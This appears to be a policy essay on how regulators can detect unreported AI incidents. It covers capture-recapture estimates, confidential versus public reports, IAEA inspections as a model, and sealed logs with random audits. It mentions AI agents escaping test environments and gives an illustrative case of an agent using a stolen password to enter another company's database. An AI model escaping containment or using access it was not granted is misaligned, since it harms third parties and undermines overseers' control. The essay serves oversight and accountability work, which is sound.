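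The larger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. If incidents are copied from one list to the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. For example, if the outsiders read the developer's published reports and add the 6 incidents they had missed, their list grows to 14 and the overlap to 10. The estimate becomes 10 × 14 / 10 = 14, which implies that no incident is missing from both lists.

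OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, seems to be based on news of Anthropic's own disclosure. It is useful as a record, but it shouldn't count as a separate discovery of the incident.

The estimate is also too low when some incidents are easier for everyone to find than others. A break-in that crashes a company's website will probably appear on both lists, while a quiet misuse of a password may appear on neither.

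The outsiders' list can't be used to estimate how many incidents never left the developer's network. Suppose 4 of the developer's 10 incidents were internal, so outsiders could not have found them. The other 6, with the outsiders' 8 and an overlap of 4, give an estimate of 6 × 8 / 4 = 12 incidents that left the network, of which the developer found half. If it also found half of its internal incidents, there were 8 of those and the total is still 20. If it found only a fifth, there were 20 internal incidents and the total is 32.

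Some errors push the estimate up. Journalists and researchers often look for incidents that a developer hasn't disclosed, which makes the overlap too small. If it fell from 4 to 2, the estimate would double to 40. The September counts of previously undisclosed websites are an extreme case. They exclude everything already disclosed, so the overlap is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The overlap is also too small if the two lists describe one incident so differently that nobody matches the entries. Wrong attribution inflates the estimate too. If 2 of the outsiders' 8 incidents involved another company's agents and weren't on the developer's list, the correct estimate would be 10 × 6 / 4 = 15 instead of 20.

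If the outsiders searched for AI incidents independently of the developer's disclosures, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists. A regulator could make the method more reliable by collecting reports from affected organisations before the developer publishes its own, recording how each party first learned of an incident, and using one definition for both lists.

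## Can reports that stay confidential convince the public?

Most checks for missing incidents depend on someone reading material that the public never sees, such as raw logs and the cases a developer decided not to count. A regulator or auditor with this access may be satisfied, but everyone else must then decide how far to trust the regulator or auditor, much as they had to decide how far to trust the developer.

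### What secrecy buys

Developers have less reason to withhold secrets from a regulator that can keep them confidential. They can therefore explain in a confidential report exactly how an agent escaped its test environment, even before anyone has fixed the flaw.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies will limit what they tell each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the government.

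The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in this argument, although pilots' use of a confidential system also supports it. The Forum's second point goes too far if it means that a company could warn five rivals about a dangerous failure and never tell the government. A law can avoid this problem by making the duty to report depend on what happened, whether or not the company has discussed it with anyone.

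### What publicity buys

Making an incident public lets more experts help work out what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena point out that most of the experts who helped make sense of the Hugging Face breach work outside government, and some were employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They asked how hard it had been to escape the test environment and whether the agents' instructions had pushed them towards breaking out. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn other companies, because many may use the same flawed software.

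Confidentiality encourages developers to file more reports, but it leaves fewer people to read them. Suppose developers have ten incidents worth learning from. If reports are confidential, developers file all ten, but a small agency works out the cause of only three. If reports are public, developers file five, and outside readers work out the cause of four. Public reporting explains more incidents in this example, but confidential reporting would explain more if the agency had enough good staff to work out five or more. The case for confidentiality therefore depends on how capable the agency is.

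Public trust in confidential reports also depends on whether the regulator acts on what it knows. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated how much vitamin A and C they contained. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless gave up checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

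Those labels were inaccurate even though they were public. But a competitor or consumer group can buy a product and test it, and the drinks company POM Wonderful took Coca-Cola to court over the label on a pomegranate drink. If only the regulator holds an incident report, nobody outside the regulator can check it or challenge it in this way.

A regulator may also be unable to share what it knows, even if it wants to. California's confidentiality rules keep incident reports from the public, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies for the governor and legislators may have parts blacked out.

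### When publicity changes nothing

Shen and colleagues studied rules about training data, but the three problems they found also apply to incidents. One is that the law may require facts that don't answer the question it was meant to address, such as incident counts published without any figure for monitoring.

California's law on training data names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely for enforcement on a general consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

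Even accurate information may have no effect if people can't use it. American home loans come with 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and don't stop predatory lending. Disclosure rules may also lead companies to over-report. After the United States required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient because they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. AI developers could similarly fill a public register with trivial incidents, making the serious ones harder to find.

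Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. These readers need more detail than ordinary customers, and some could receive part of it in confidence.

### Dividing a report among its readers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sending different parts of a developer's information to different recipients.

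| Information | Government | Other developers that take part | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, including training compute and upcoming training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, including incidents, near-misses and safety test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations, including safeguards and security standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An incident report under this plan would describe what the model did but leave out its design, data and training compute. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. They might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. If a report could damage a developer's reputation, other developers and experts might receive it without the company's name, but the government would still see the name.

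Some of these protections look weak. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers can sometimes guess which company wrote an anonymous report, and this would be easy when only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A developer could also submit reports of a few trivial incidents and receive reports of serious ones in return. Safety and capability information also overlap, because a method for making a model safer may reveal how to make it more capable.

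The table does not include the public, which is a bigger gap here. Kolt and colleagues want the government recipient to be technically competent, secure, independent and able to act, but citizens would have no way to tell whether it met those standards.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes giving the public more information about withheld material, including that it exists and who is responsible for withholding it. The proposal covers research papers rather than incident reports, but the method would work for both. It sets out four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A public log records what kind of material the researchers withheld, the level they chose, the date for reconsidering it, and the names of the people who made the decision. If others challenge the decision,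 a second committee reviews it, and at least half of that committee's members must be new.

### What "no problem found" is worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 developers are hiding a serious incident. A regulator checks all 100 and finds 60% of the hidden incidents, so it catches 12 developers and clears the other 88. Eight of those 88, or about 9%, are hiding an incident. If the check finds only 5% of hidden incidents, the regulator catches one developer and clears 99, of which 19, or about 19%, are hiding an incident.

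In general, if a share h of developers hide an incident and the check finds a share d of these, the chance that a cleared developer is hiding one is:

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

This formula assumes that the regulator never accuses an innocent developer. The table shows the result when h is 20%.

| Share of hidden incidents that the check finds | Chance that a cleared developer is hiding one |
|---|---|
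| 5% | 19% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 79% | 5% |
| 96% | 1% |

The public usually doesn't know which row applies. If people think the regulator is equally likely to be using the 60% check or the 5% check, the chance for a cleared developer is about 14%. People therefore give a thorough regulator too little credit and a lazy one too much.

A thorough regulator can help convince the public by publishing evidence of how well its checks work, such as the share of staged incidents that its auditors found. The unravelling argument then gives people reason to suspect that a regulator has weak checks if it keeps this figure secret.

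Publishing bad findings also makes the good ones more believable. In the example, a regulator with the 60% check has an 88% chance of clearing any one developer, so it would clear 30 in a row only about 2% of the time. A regulator with the 5% check would do so about 74% of the time. A long series of clean findings could mean that developers hide less than people thought, but it should also make people wonder whether the regulator is checking carefully.

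### How nuclear inspectors report in public

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, but it has to keep most of what it learns secret. Its basic documents, collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), require it to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and generally prohibit publishing what inspectors obtain.

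The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes its conclusions and makes clear how far each one goes. It reported that during 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these states remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared activity.

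An AI regulator could assess soundness and completeness separately, with one finding that the reported incidents are accurately described and a stronger one that it found no sign of unreported incidents. Many developers would probably get only the first finding for some years, and the public would learn something from it.

The IAEA can also publish unfavourable findings. According to a European Union statement, the agency could reach no conclusion in 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. That year, the head of the IAEA announced that three Iranian sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Some countries' agreements suspend both the requirement to submit an initial report on their nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA acknowledges that its ability to reach a credible conclusion in these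 cases is "significantly affected".

The Iranian case also shows how late a finding can come. An IAEA (2025) report dates the questions about possible undeclared material to 2019, about 15 years after the programme ended. The agency's governing board restricted the report at first and released it on 5 March 2025.

Outsiders also learn too little about how thorough the inspections were. FDD (2017), an American think tank, complained that readers of the agency's yearly report could no longer connect its conclusions with how far inspectors had met their own targets for quantity and speed. The public sees who passed but has to guess at d in the formula above. FDD thought the agency could explain more without revealing confidential information.

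Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI regulators because they can weigh and count the material a state has declared. This makes nuclear safeguards a better model for checking training compute than for checking incidents.

### What outsiders know about the companies' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs a very different kind of confidential system. All its member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The system currently covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models (such as ways to get around safeguards), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or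 planning how to respond to incidents.

In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, the member companies report on their own success. The update states that they have "successfully shared" information about threats and vulnerabilities and that this supported their efforts to make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of items, so readers can't tell whether the companies shared ten or ten thousand. It also includes no case that outsiders could examine and no indication of how much each company contributed.

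A reply in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the members will enforce it. One use of the system became known through unnamed sources, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying is partly a security issue, but it also costs the companies money, so this case is weak evidence that they would share information that embarrasses them.

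| What outsiders can check | Nuclear safeguards | Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Published in detail | A summary of topics and permitted uses |
| Who gathers the evidence | The agency's inspectors | The companies themselves |
| Findings about each participant | A yearly conclusion about each state | None |
| Bad findings | Sometimes public | None so far |
| How thorough the checks are | Partly | Not at all |

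The agreement may still work well for its purpose of helping engineers at different companies fix problems. But a government shouldn't treat membership as evidence that a company reports its incidents.

The same questions will apply to a safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. People outside the industry will have little reason to trust it unless it can publish findings against its founders.

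### One report, from the event to publication

A regulator could combine these ideas with sealed logs, random audits and technical proofs. No government runs such a system yet, so the dates and numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a developer's agent, during a test on 3 March, uses a stolen password to enter another company's database.

1. **Sealed record.** A logging system that the agent can't reach records the login. Every week, the developer publishes one hash code that fixes the content of all its logs and incident records. It does this even in weeks without incidents, so a new code doesn't alert anyone.
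2. **Notice.** The developer's monitors flag the login on 12 March. The developer adds an incident record, and on 14 March it sends a short notice to the regulator and to the other company. The regulator gets a full report within 30 days.
3. **Random audit.** In April, auditors chosen by the regulator visit the developer. They pick parts of the log at random, with extra ones from high-risk tests, and compare them with the published codes and the list of incidents. The regulator has also arranged some staged incidents to see how many the developer's monitors catch.
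4. **Public facts.** In May, the regulator publishes a few facts about the developer and states its own conclusion.
5. **Delayed release.** A year later, the full report becomes public automatically, except for passages that are still dangerous or that identify a victim who wants to stay anonymous.

A redacted document no longer matches the hash code of the original. The developer can solve this by hashing each paragraph separately and combining the codes in a Merkle tree, then publishing the readable paragraphs and only the codes of the redacted ones. Anyone can then recompute the combined code, confirm that the readable paragraphs are unchanged, and count the redacted ones. The developer also has to attach a secret random number to each paragraph before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a short redacted entry, such as a severity rating, by hashing every likely answer.

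The public facts in May might look like this:

| Fact | Example | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute band of each released model | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | A proof based on the training record, and a count of the developer's chips | Whether the law counts the right computation |
| Incidents by severity | 1 serious, 6 moderate, 21 minor | Sealed records and the audit | Incidents that nobody noticed |
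| Delay between event and notice | 11 days for the serious incident | The developer's log and the recipients' own records | When an employee first understood what had happened |
| Share of agent activity monitored | 80% | Logs compared with chip use | Whether the other 20% was riskier |

Together, these facts let an outsider estimate the total number of incidents. If the monitors caught 70% of the staged incidents, the developer had about 28 / (0.8 × 0.7) = 50 incidents, assuming that the unmonitored activity was similar and the staged incidents were realistic. Kolt and colleagues would give compute figures only to governments, but rivals would learn little from a band this wide. Publishing it only after the model is on sale also avoids revealing a training run in progress.

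### A dishonest developer

Suppose the developer decides to hide the break-in. If the login is already in the sealed log, the developer can't delete it without causing a mismatch. It also can't add an incident record in June, after a newspaper finds out, and backdate it to March. It could record the incident as minor instead of serious, but with only 28 records, the auditors can read all of them and correct the rating.

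The developer's best option for hiding an incident is to leave it off the list and hope that nobody checks that part of the log. Suppose the audit has a 30% chance of finding it, the other company involved has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting it, and there is a 20% chance that an employee tells the regulator. If these chances are independent, the chance that the regulator finds out is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 61%. If 20% of developers hide an incident like this, about 9% of the developers the regulator clears are hiding one.

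If the incident stays inside the developer's own network, the regulator's chance of finding out drops to 44%, and the chance that a cleared developer had an incident rises to about 12%. If the log also missed the incident, only the employee can reveal it, and the chance that a cleared developer had one rises to about 17%. The public then learns very little from a clean finding, and the regulator should state openly that the finding covers logged incidents much better than unlogged ones.

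### A passive regulator

If the regulator does nothing, the public can see that it has missed its May deadline for a conclusion. It is harder to tell if the regulator approves every developer without checking. The law could require it to publish the number of audits it carried out and the results of the staged incidents, although the regulator could still make the staged incidents too easy.

Automatic release is probably the better protection. If reports stay secret until a regulator decides to publish them, a regulator that does nothing keeps them secret forever. With automatic release, it would have to act to prevent publication, and a public log like Navaie's would show each extension of secrecy, who approved it and when it would next be reconsidered. A regulator that had extended secrecy for all of its last 40 reports would have to explain why. Once the reports were public, outsiders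 could check whether it had overlooked a pattern, such as the same fault causing five break-ins.

However, a year is a long time in AI, and releasing the reports can reveal only what developers reported. Sending the full reports to a few independent experts straight away would let them check the regulator's work.

### A leak

Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 64% with 50. This is a good reason to keep the group of experts small and divide subjects among them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest sending information about dangerous capabilities to only some of the government bodies involved.

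The scheme limits the damage from a break-in at the regulator by leaving the raw logs and model weights with the developer, where auditors read what they need. A thief would get notices and incident reports but no training records, and couldn't reconstruct anything from the published codes.

If a leaked report includes its secret random numbers, the codes let anyone confirm that it is genuine, so the developer can't dismiss it as a forgery. A fake report would fail the same test, which protects the developer from invented scandals. But a company that has seen a rival embarrassed by a verified leak may become more guarded in what it writes down. Voluntary reports of near-misses would probably decline first, because developers can legally stop sending them.
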